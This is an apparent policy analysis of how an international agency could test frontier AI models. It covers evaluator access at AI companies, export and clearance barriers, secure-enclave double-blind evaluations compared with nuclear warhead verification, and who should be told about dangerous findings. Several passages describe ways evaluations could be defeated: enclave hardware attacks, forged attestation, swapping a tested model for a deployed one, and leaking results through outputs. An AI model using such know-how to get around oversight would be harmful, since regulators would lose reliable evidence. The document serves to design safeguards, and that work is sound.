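METR's terms of access have changed quickly. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including material withheld from the public, and judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control, according to METR's summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

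A further review in October 2026 was done under older, stricter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but if the company had vetoed the review, readers would never have known it existed.

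Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised more generous terms in September, pledging to give evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish their key findings, including what access they did not receive. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival developers, expressed support within hours. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

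In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

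The IAEA also withholds most of its evidence, but its measuring methods are public and well established. Cotra argues that the science of loss-of-control risk (the danger that people lose control of AI systems) has no such settled methods, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on private judgement. This is the best argument for publishing more than a verdict. Like METR, a new agency would start without settled methods, so governments would have less reason to believe its findings than the IAEA's.

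The companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The pledge also allows for very different kinds of work, since an auditor might only confirm that a company followed its own procedures, while an evaluator would try to find out what the model can do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments inside companies, with a detailed report at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate urgent concerns.

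### When the evaluators come from many countries

Britain and the United States, close allies with a long history of sharing intelligence, have already tested models together, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. But an international agency would bring in evaluators from countries that the host government distrusts, and national laws would restrict what those evaluators could see.

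American export rules treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country counts, and the rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. International organisations also count as foreign, so a company could not avoid the rule by sending its files to the agency instead of to individual evaluators.

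The company would not always need a licence. Published information is exempt, and much ordinary software can go to most countries without one. Details of advanced chips are more likely to need a licence, especially if the evaluator is Chinese. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of the most capable closed models to its control list. In May it announced that it would not enforce the rule, though a future government could restore it. The test results might also need a licence, because the United States controls unpublished technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens, and a model's answer could contain such technology.

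China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An agency could therefore query a Chinese model from Geneva, but it might need permission to run a copy there. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

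American rules, too, are generally less of an obstacle to people who only query a model than to people who study its source code or design. In both countries, then, the law hinders black-box access least, although that kind of access is the most likely to miss a hidden ability. A treaty that promised the agency deep access would achieve little unless each host country also changed its export rules or gave the agency a standing licence.

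Security clearances are a separate obstacle, because governments issue them and decide whose to accept. NATO members recognise one another's clearances, but a team of Americans and Chinese would have no such arrangement. The problem is worst for nuclear weapons, because American law treats weapon designs as secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them, so a foreign evaluator might not be allowed to grade a model's answer. The IAEA faced a similar difficulty when Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and handed over warhead drawings, which the agency left to inspectors from nuclear-armed states. An AI agency could do the same with nuclear questions, but every other member would have to trust a few governments' experts.

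Excluding a rival country's evaluators from a team would also make its findings less credible to that country. If the US government rejects the Chinese evaluator on a team testing an American model, the model's secrets are safer, but China loses the one team member whose word it would readily accept. China might respond by rejecting an American evaluator for its own models, and third countries, which have far fewer specialists, would have to test both countries' models. The agency could keep the Chinese evaluator on the team but withhold the training recipe from them, though they could not then vouch for conclusions that depended on it.

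Rival governments would also need to know that a company had not shown the team a doctored model or a selective set of files. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and recommend that the industry start with the first, which matches the best current practice. An agency that relied on today's methods would therefore have to accept much of what companies told and showed it without being able to rule out deception, even though the companies' governments do not trust each other.

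*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra 2026) discusses a much more radical solution from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree to see all of each other's AI research, and each could object to work it found dangerous. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one researcher could see, and anyone could run the same experiments. The two countries would then have few technical secrets left for an evaluator to leak. But they would need to trust each other enough to sign the agreement, and the shared experiments would include fine-tuning, which can bring out a model's dangerous abilities as well as measure them.

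## Can a model be tested without either side revealing its secrets?

Engineers are also working on a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. In an ordinary test, either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers or the developer hands over its weights, so one side has to risk revealing its secrets.

Evaluators have long relied on contracts and promises not to keep logs to protect their test questions, but a contract can't rule out an accidental leak. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. They know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator readable frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep a test secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective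 external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly, perhaps because companies usually set the terms of access.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that promises to dismantle warheads could dismantle dummies instead and keep the real ones, so inspectors need to check that each warhead is genuine. But a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead also reveals much about its design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) states that fear of such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

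The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device or procedure that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the planned instrument, which would measure neutrons and gamma rays from a closed container. It would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The inspectors would see only a pass or a fail.

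The instrument's computers had no hard drives and kept secret data only in memory that went blank when the power was off. If anyone interfered during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power. The inspectors could also run the instrument in an open mode on unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data. The measuring electronics received no signal indicating the mode, so good results in open mode gave some assurance about measurements in secret mode.

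The secrecy made faults hard to find. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information, so they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Political support for the programme faded before any inspector could use the instrument on a real stockpile, but scientists continued the work and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

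Both sides also have reasons to tamper with a barrier. The host might want it to pass a dummy, and the inspectors might want it to record the secret data. Specialists use "authentication" for the inspectors' confidence in the equipment and "certification" for the host's, and the two can conflict. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the checks that reassured the host also gave it opportunities to tamper. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host could partly disassemble it for eight hours with an inspector present, and stored it between inspections.

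Britain and Norway tried to avoid this conflict by designing a barrier together from 2007. Each country built a prototype from the same design, which showed a green light for fissile material and a red light for anything else (Hoibraten, 2011). *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that a later version could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory, after tests on real samples in Scotland. The team wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to check. Although the two countries were friendly and had worked together for eight years, they still called the device a research tool.

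### Simpler devices and secrets nobody measures

Much of the difficulty comes from the electronics. An ordinary information barrier may contain chips with millions of components, each too small for an X-ray to show, so nobody can rule out a hidden function. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026) describes a barrier built without digital chips or software. It has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or take apart. The raw signal passes through only 15 of them. In a trial, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead part, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a dummy. But someone could still swap a part during shipping, and the team has not worked out how two countries would certify the rest of the equipment.

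Another method, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), never measures the secret. It uses detectors in which neutrons leave countable bubbles. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to the exact opposite of a genuine warhead's neutron image, with more bubbles where the warhead blocks more neutrons. The parties then place the warhead between the neutron beam and the detectors. If it is genuine, the two images add up to the same total everywhere, about 1,200 bubbles in the paper's experiment, as if nothing had stood in the beam. A dummy would leave a visible pattern. The inspector already knows the expected total, so learns nothing about the design of a genuine warhead.

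A host could try to cheat by preparing false detectors that match its dummies, but the inspector decides at random which detectors go with which item. Suppose there are ten items, nine of them dummies, and the host prepares nine false sets of detectors. The cheat succeeds for certain only if the one honest set lands on the one genuine warhead. With n items and a probability β that a mismatched pair passes anyway, the host escapes with a probability of at most

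1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

For n = 10 and β = 0.1, this is 19%, and an independent second round cuts it to about 4%. The researchers tried the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, not on weapons.

AI evaluators can also use a machine that gives only a restricted answer, but they cannot make it this simple. NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used to run AI models, has about 80 billion transistors. Anyone who wants to hide a test from the company and the weights from the evaluator must therefore rely on chips that neither side can fully inspect.

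### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the computer's operator. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory. The key stays inside the chip, so an operator who reads the memory sees only encrypted data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

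Users also need to know what the enclave will do with their secrets. For this, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of which software is running. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and the report lists these hashes. Each user supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

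A hash only shows that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, users need reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. An evaluator who lacks the skill to do this can rely on someone else's check. If the operator has substituted a different program, one honest person who rebuilds the code can expose it by publishing the mismatch.

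Trask and colleagues combine these parts using PySyft, a free program from the nonprofit OpenMined. An AI agency might run a test as follows.

1. The agency and the company agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. Whoever rents it can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.

2. Each side requests an attestation report and compares the hashes with the software it expects.

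3. The company uploads a mock model that gives meaningless answers in the right format, and the agency uploads invented questions. Each side can now write code that will work with the other's secrets without having seen them.

4. The company sends in the weights and the agency sends in the real questions, both through encrypted connections. Each side also submits its code and can black out confidential passages. A program checks that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave.

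5. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

A cloud provider might be able to break these protections without the chip manufacturer's help, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that the two would have to collude. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to the chipmaker AMD's enclave technology, states that the design's security also depends on whoever physically hosts the machine not attacking the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) recounts two practical attacks, disclosed by researchers in 2025, that extract secrets from enclaves by attaching a device to the machine. A software update can't remove the underlying weakness because it is in the processor's encryption hardware.

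Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe and to leave no back door in the chip. The manufacturer keeps the lowest layers of software secret, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Users also depend on whoever reviewed the rest of the code, because attestation only confirms which program the enclave is running and would not reveal a serious flaw in it.

### The 2024 pilot

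OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic tried a test of this kind in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say they believe it was the first practical use of an H100 enclave for an AI evaluation across two organisations. No real secrets were at risk, because GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

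Anthropic and the institute each set up a server with its real file and a mock version. A third machine, on Microsoft's cloud, held the enclave. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock files. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and they could check the enclave through attestation services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA. The enclave received the model and the questions, ran the test, sent the answers to the researcher and shut down.

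The organisers report that the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 27 minutes or so proposing, reviewing and approving the computation. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a less precise figure for the run of under two hours.

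That delay would matter in a serious evaluation. An evaluator who revised the code 20 times, with a similar review each time, would wait about nine hours for approval. The parties could approve a range of tests in advance, but approving a wider range would give a careless or dishonest evaluator more ways to extract secrets.

The pilot protected the files but exposed other information that could be sensitive. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, which in a real test might reveal what worried the government. The outside researcher could see the model's entire architecture, which companies normally keep secret. Because the model and the questions were already public, the pilot could show that the procedure worked but not that a company would risk a valuable model on it.

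### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that two outside organisations had separately tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is fairly cheap.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

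Both tests ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave that combined an Intel processor with a single NVIDIA H100. Google sent the weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent in encrypted prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, which its staff then graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The same setup would keep an agency's questions and any dangerous answers out of the company's log.

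The technical report does not give the model's scores or the number of prompts, so it is evidence about the testing procedure, not about Gemini's safety. It also describes several gaps in the protection. Gemini ran partly on proprietary Google code, which would have taken too much work to replace with open-source parts, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or limit it to an agreed list of functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they couldn't reproduce the exact files because each build included private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

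Google thus developed the model, owned the computers and vouched for them. The usual argument for enclaves depends on the cloud provider having little reason to help the developer spy on the evaluator, but here the provider and the developer were the same company. There is no evidence that Google looked at the prompts. The arrangement protects well against prompts leaking accidentally into training data, which was one of its main purposes, but a developer determined to read them would have had several ways to try. Running the next test on another company's cloud would remove one of these weaknesses, although Google would then have to trust a competitor with the machine that held its model's weights.

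The model was also small enough to run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion bytes of weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold them. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the organisers of the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary details about the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use larger groups of chips with encrypted connections. They put the loss of computing speed below 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle.

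### How much can the results give away?

Even a perfect enclave has to release something, or there would be no point in running the test. The size of the output sets a limit on how much of the model could escape with it. Suppose the weights take up 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the agency asks 10,000 questions. This is a realistic number, since AILuminate has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

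Each pass or fail is one bit, so a full list of 10,000 results contains at most 10,000 bits. If the enclave releases the answers themselves, at 500 tokens each, the agency receives 5 million tokens. A model that chooses each token from about 131,000 possibilities conveys at most 17 bits per token, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The answers therefore contain at most 85 million bits.

| What the enclave releases | Maximum information | Tests needed to export all the weights |
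|---|---|---|
| The total number of passes | Under 14 bits | About 600 billion |
| A pass or fail for each question | 10,000 bits | 800 million |
| All the answers in full | 85 million bits | About 94,000 |

These are worst cases, in which someone has rigged the code to smuggle out weights disguised as results. Answers from unrigged code would reveal far less. At three full tests a day, the rigged code would take about 86 years to export the weights, so they are safe even if the agency reads every answer.

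The limit disappears if evaluators also want the probability of every possible next token. At 16 bits per probability, 5 million tokens would produce about 10¹³ bits, which is more than the weights contain. Much of this would be repetitive, but the output would no longer be too small to reveal all the weights. The parties would have to restrict which probabilities left the enclave, or analyse them inside it.

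The number of bits is a poor measure of danger, however. One 500-token answer contains at most 8,500 bits, fewer than the list of passes and fails, but it could be a working method for making a poison. The 5 million tokens of answers could also help a rival train an imitation of the model. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* suggests a better measure for warheads, based on what inspectors already knew, which design details matter and how much the inspection taught them. An AI agency could apply the same measure to its results, so that an answer copied from a school textbook would count for almost nothing, however long it was.

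The agency could avoid collecting hazardous answers by grading them inside the enclave and releasing only the marks. This would require an automatic grader, probably another AI model, and the agency might not notice if the grader marked a confident but useless answer as dangerous. The engineers who built the plutonium instrument had the same trouble with faults they couldn't see. AVERI avoided this problem by having people read the answers, but any dangerous answers then left the enclave. As a compromise, an agency could let a few cleared experts read a random sample and compare their marks with the grader's.

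### When a government owns the machine

Google would have risked its reputation by attacking its own enclave. A government might not expect that penalty, and it can put a laboratory and years of work into breaking a single machine. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China could check each other's models. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state, though they are uncertain how hard the chips would be to subvert. They warn that if the hardware has unfixable flaws, countries could need several years to gain high confidence in even simple guarantees, such as that the evaluators had tested the right model.

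*TEE Anchor* points out that the attacks of 2025 require physical access, so machines in closely guarded data centres resist them better. This helps a company that rents a machine from a reputable provider, but it helps rival states much less, because the guards may work for the government that wants to break in. China would also have to believe that the US government had not obtained the manufacturers' keys or a back door, since AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American.

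A government that broke into an enclave in its own country could read the agency's questions, though the agency could replace them. If the government also extracted the chip's signing key, it could forge an attestation report for a test that never took place, and the agency could then certify a dangerous model as safe. Moving the machine to the agency's headquarters would make forgery harder, but it would give the agency's staff and host country a chance to steal the weights.

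Scher and Thiergart discuss several alternatives. The simplest is to send inspectors to watch the company's staff run the evaluation, or to run it alongside them with access to the code. This needs no new technology, but it exposes much more to the inspectors, and a company could still try to show them the wrong model. Inspectors could also work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, where they could fine-tune the model or study its internals. Such work is awkward in an enclave because both sides must approve each new piece of code. Scher and Thiergart call this shared computing infrastructure "a tall order", and the two governments would have to agree on who built it, supplied the chips and guarded it.

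Engineers could also add protection to existing chips. The proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, would pair each AI chip with a secure processor that could record the contents of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicated with. A tamper-proof enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Newly designed chips could be more secure but would take longer. In either case, each government would have to check that the other had not altered the protective hardware, as with the New START equipment.

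More speculatively, the two countries could build an AI evaluator together. It would examine the model, fine-tune it if necessary and report only a conclusion that revealed no secrets. Both governments would have to trust the evaluator's competence and its resistance to manipulation, which may be no easier than trusting a chip. Scher and Thiergart also mention that a state could steal its rival's model and test it at home, which would require no cooperation but is not something an agency could reasonably request.

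An agency that had to start soon would do best to rely mainly on inspectors and add enclaves where the host has little to gain from breaking them. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. Enclaves are already suitable when a friendly government's institute tests a company's model, but the published evidence does not yet support relying on them when a team that includes Americans tests a Chinese model, or the reverse.

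### Is the tested model the one people use?

A company could submit a harmless model for testing and release a more dangerous one. Comparing hashes is a fairly direct way to detect this. During the evaluation, the enclave hashes the weights and the code that runs them, and the agency keeps the result. The company later runs the public version in enclaves too, and their attestation reports include hashes calculated the same way. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A typical hash is 48 bytes long and gives nobody a practical way to reconstruct the weights.

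Companies can already run deployed AI services in enclaves. Google Cloud reports that Apple's private AI service uses them on Google's machines, with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take one to four years to develop a method for proving that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. To verify the training, inspectors would re-run parts of it and check that the resulting weights matched the company's records.

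Matching hashes provide only limited evidence. Any update to the weights changes the hash, even a harmless one, so the agency would need a rule for which updates require a new test. The company can also change a model's behaviour without touching the weights, for example by giving it new tools or removing a filter that blocks dangerous requests, so the hash would have to cover these parts as well. A matching report covers only the machines that produced it. The company could run a different model elsewhere, and finding it would require some way of monitoring the company's other chips.

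Without enclaves, the agency can repeat part of its test on the public service and compare the results. If the model answered 10 of 100 virology questions correctly in the evaluation and the public version answers 60, the two versions differ. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. The company might also recognise the agency's account and send its questions to the approved model, so the agency would have to ask them anonymously. Each use would also reveal the questions to the company through its logs.

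Governments can also look for signs that a country is using a much more capable model than the one it submitted. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a powerful model would probably have visible effects on the economy or the armed forces. But they note that two important uses, cyber operations and developing further AI, may be hard to detect from outside. A company that kept its best model for its own research might leave few such signs, so the agency would rely more on staff interviews and whistleblowers.

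## Who should be told when a test finds a dangerous capability?

An enclave can hide an agency's questions from a company, but somebody has to read the answers, and a few answers may be dangerous. The agency has to decide whom to tell about those. The company needs to know so that it can fix the model. Member states will argue that they joined the agency to hear about such results, but some of them don't keep secrets well.

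### Three parts of a dangerous finding

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also raise the risk, because it shows people with bad intentions where to look.

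A report on an AI test can contain several kinds of dangerous information. Suppose a model helps amateurs complete a laboratory step that they usually fail. The report may state that the model has this capability, explain the prompts evaluators used to elicit it, and reproduce the model's answers. The statement that the capability exists is at most a dangerous idea, while the answers are dangerous data. How dangerous the prompts are depends on who can use the model. If only the company can run it, the prompts are of little use to an outsider. If anyone can download the weights, publishing the prompts is nearly the same as publishing the answers.

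A government that may ask for a delayed launch needs to know that the capability exists and how sure the evaluators are. A rival developer needs to know roughly how the evaluators got the model to show the capability, so that it can check its own models. Few people need the model's answers, apart from the experts who check the grading and the engineers who build filters. The agency should therefore put the finding, the method and the answers in three separate documents from the start, because splitting a single report later is slow and can cause disputes over what to remove.

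### Telling everyone or telling a few

Every additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each government that holds a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. With n governments and t years, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99^(nt)

If each government that holds a secret has an independent 1% chance of leaking it each year, the chance of a leak in the first year is about 5% with five governments and about 86% with 193, the number that belong to the OPCW. The risk also grows with time. Five governments have about a 1% chance of leaking a software flaw they hold for three months, but a 78% chance of leaking a biological method they hold for thirty years. Nobody knows the true annual rate, and some governments are much more careful than others, but telling only a few governments is clearly not enough to protect a method that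 stays dangerous for decades.

Telling only a few governments makes the members unequal. It also hides evidence from states that may have to judge whether another state has broken the rules. Findlay explains that in the existing inspectorates, the secretariat reports its suspicions and an executive body of governments decides whether a state has failed to comply. That body has 35 members at the IAEA and 41 at the OPCW. If only six of them had read the evidence, the rest would have to vote without having seen it.

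AI has already created this kind of inequality among allies. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which NATO members could use the models most capable of cyberattacks, and that Europe was tired of waiting. A government without access to such a model has to rely on others to tell it what the model can do.

### Iraq's declaration in 2002

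On 7 December 2002 Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes, which the UN Security Council had demanded. Some passages could have helped a reader make nuclear or chemical weapons. The Council's 15 members had agreed that the inspectors would remove those passages first and that every member would then receive the same text. But the United States wanted the full version sooner, and on 8 December the Council's president, a Colombian diplomat, let the five permanent members have it. American officials took the Council's copy and duplicated it for the other four. The ten elected members waited more than a week for a much shorter edited version.

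There was a fair argument for this. The permanent members are also the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so they could learn little from the nuclear passages. The argument is weaker for chemical and biological weapons, which no treaty entitles any state to keep. Syria, then an elected member, protested that the Council had abandoned its own agreement, and Norway objected to second-class treatment. The Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the episode unfortunate.

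The edited version also left out the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Inspectors had long kept such names confidential, because suppliers who trusted them were useful informants. But a company's name does not reveal how to build a weapon, and many of the suppliers came from the permanent members or Germany, so the elected members could reasonably suspect that the cuts were protecting powerful states from embarrassment. Within days, the Berlin newspaper *die tageszeitung* published many of the names anyway.

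The cuts probably made little difference to the Council's judgement of Iraq. Hans Blix and the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, had the full text and told all 15 members that it contained little new information. The elected members could rely on these two officials, who did not work for any of the five permanent members. An AI agency's staff could do the same for its members, provided the members trusted the staff's independence.

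### Libya's weapon drawings in 2004

Libya bought its warhead drawings from the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, and handed them over when it gave up its secret nuclear programme. The IAEA put the documents under seal in January 2004, and they were flown to the United States. American and British specialists and a few IAEA inspectors from countries with nuclear weapons could read them. Other governments learned from the Director General's report that the designs existed and, in general terms, what they were for.

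The excluded states hardly complained in public. In March the IAEA's Board, most of whose members had no nuclear weapons, adopted by consensus a resolution that found Libya in breach of its obligations and praised its cooperation. The case was much easier than Iraq's because Libya had confessed and agreed to the removal. No government needed to study the drawings before voting. If a state denied that its laboratories had built a prohibited model, the governments judging it would be less willing to let others examine the evidence for them.

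The Swiss government destroyed files that its police had seized from a family of engineers who worked with Khan. It wanted to keep weapon designs from spreading, but prosecutors lost evidence they needed for a trial, and the danger remained. The IAEA later reported, in 2008, that much of the Khan network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, existed in electronic form.

An AI agency would find it harder than the IAEA did to choose who should read dangerous test results. The IAEA could use people who already knew how to build a warhead and whose governments were legally entitled to have one. No government has that right for biological weapons, and virologists who could understand a model's answer work in dozens of countries.

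### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The full papers would go only to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for the same changes in wild viruses.

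Nobody managed to set up this restricted channel. Officials would have had to choose recipients worldwide and defend every refusal, and American law made it difficult to share unclassified research with some people while denying it to others. Indonesia and Vietnam, where the virus had killed dozens of people, had a better claim to the details than most of the countries likely to get them first. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing everything after a delay would do more good than publishing part of it immediately. The Dutch government, meanwhile, made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*.

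The American board changed its mind in March, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June. The revisions had made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Michael Osterholm, who dissented, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

No known attack has used the papers, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because very few people could have repeated the work. There is more to learn from the failure of the restricted channel, which the board tried to invent after the discovery, when two journals were waiting and newspapers had already reported the main result. An AI agency could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing before its first test on who would be told and which laws would apply to those recipients.

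### Weaknesses in encryption

In 2026 AI companies differed in how they handled several discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. They published the first ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication did little harm. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because the internet was already replacing its older algorithms.

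Anthropic was more careful with its next results, which concerned lattices. These are mathematical structures behind several new standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before they became public. This gave the cryptographers time to assess the new attack, so their independent judgement was available when the results appeared. They judged that the attack needed far more computation than older ones to break the current standards.

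The companies kept a third group of findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, asked them to pause. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did, but Reuters' sources said all three had (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post).

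The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies did not name the systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told the operators of sensitive government networks to remove several older cryptographic methods, without saying whether anyone had weakened them. *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the NSA calling the threat significant in one statement and playing down any immediate danger in another, issued jointly with two other agencies. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, confirmed that the company knew more but could not give all the details yet.

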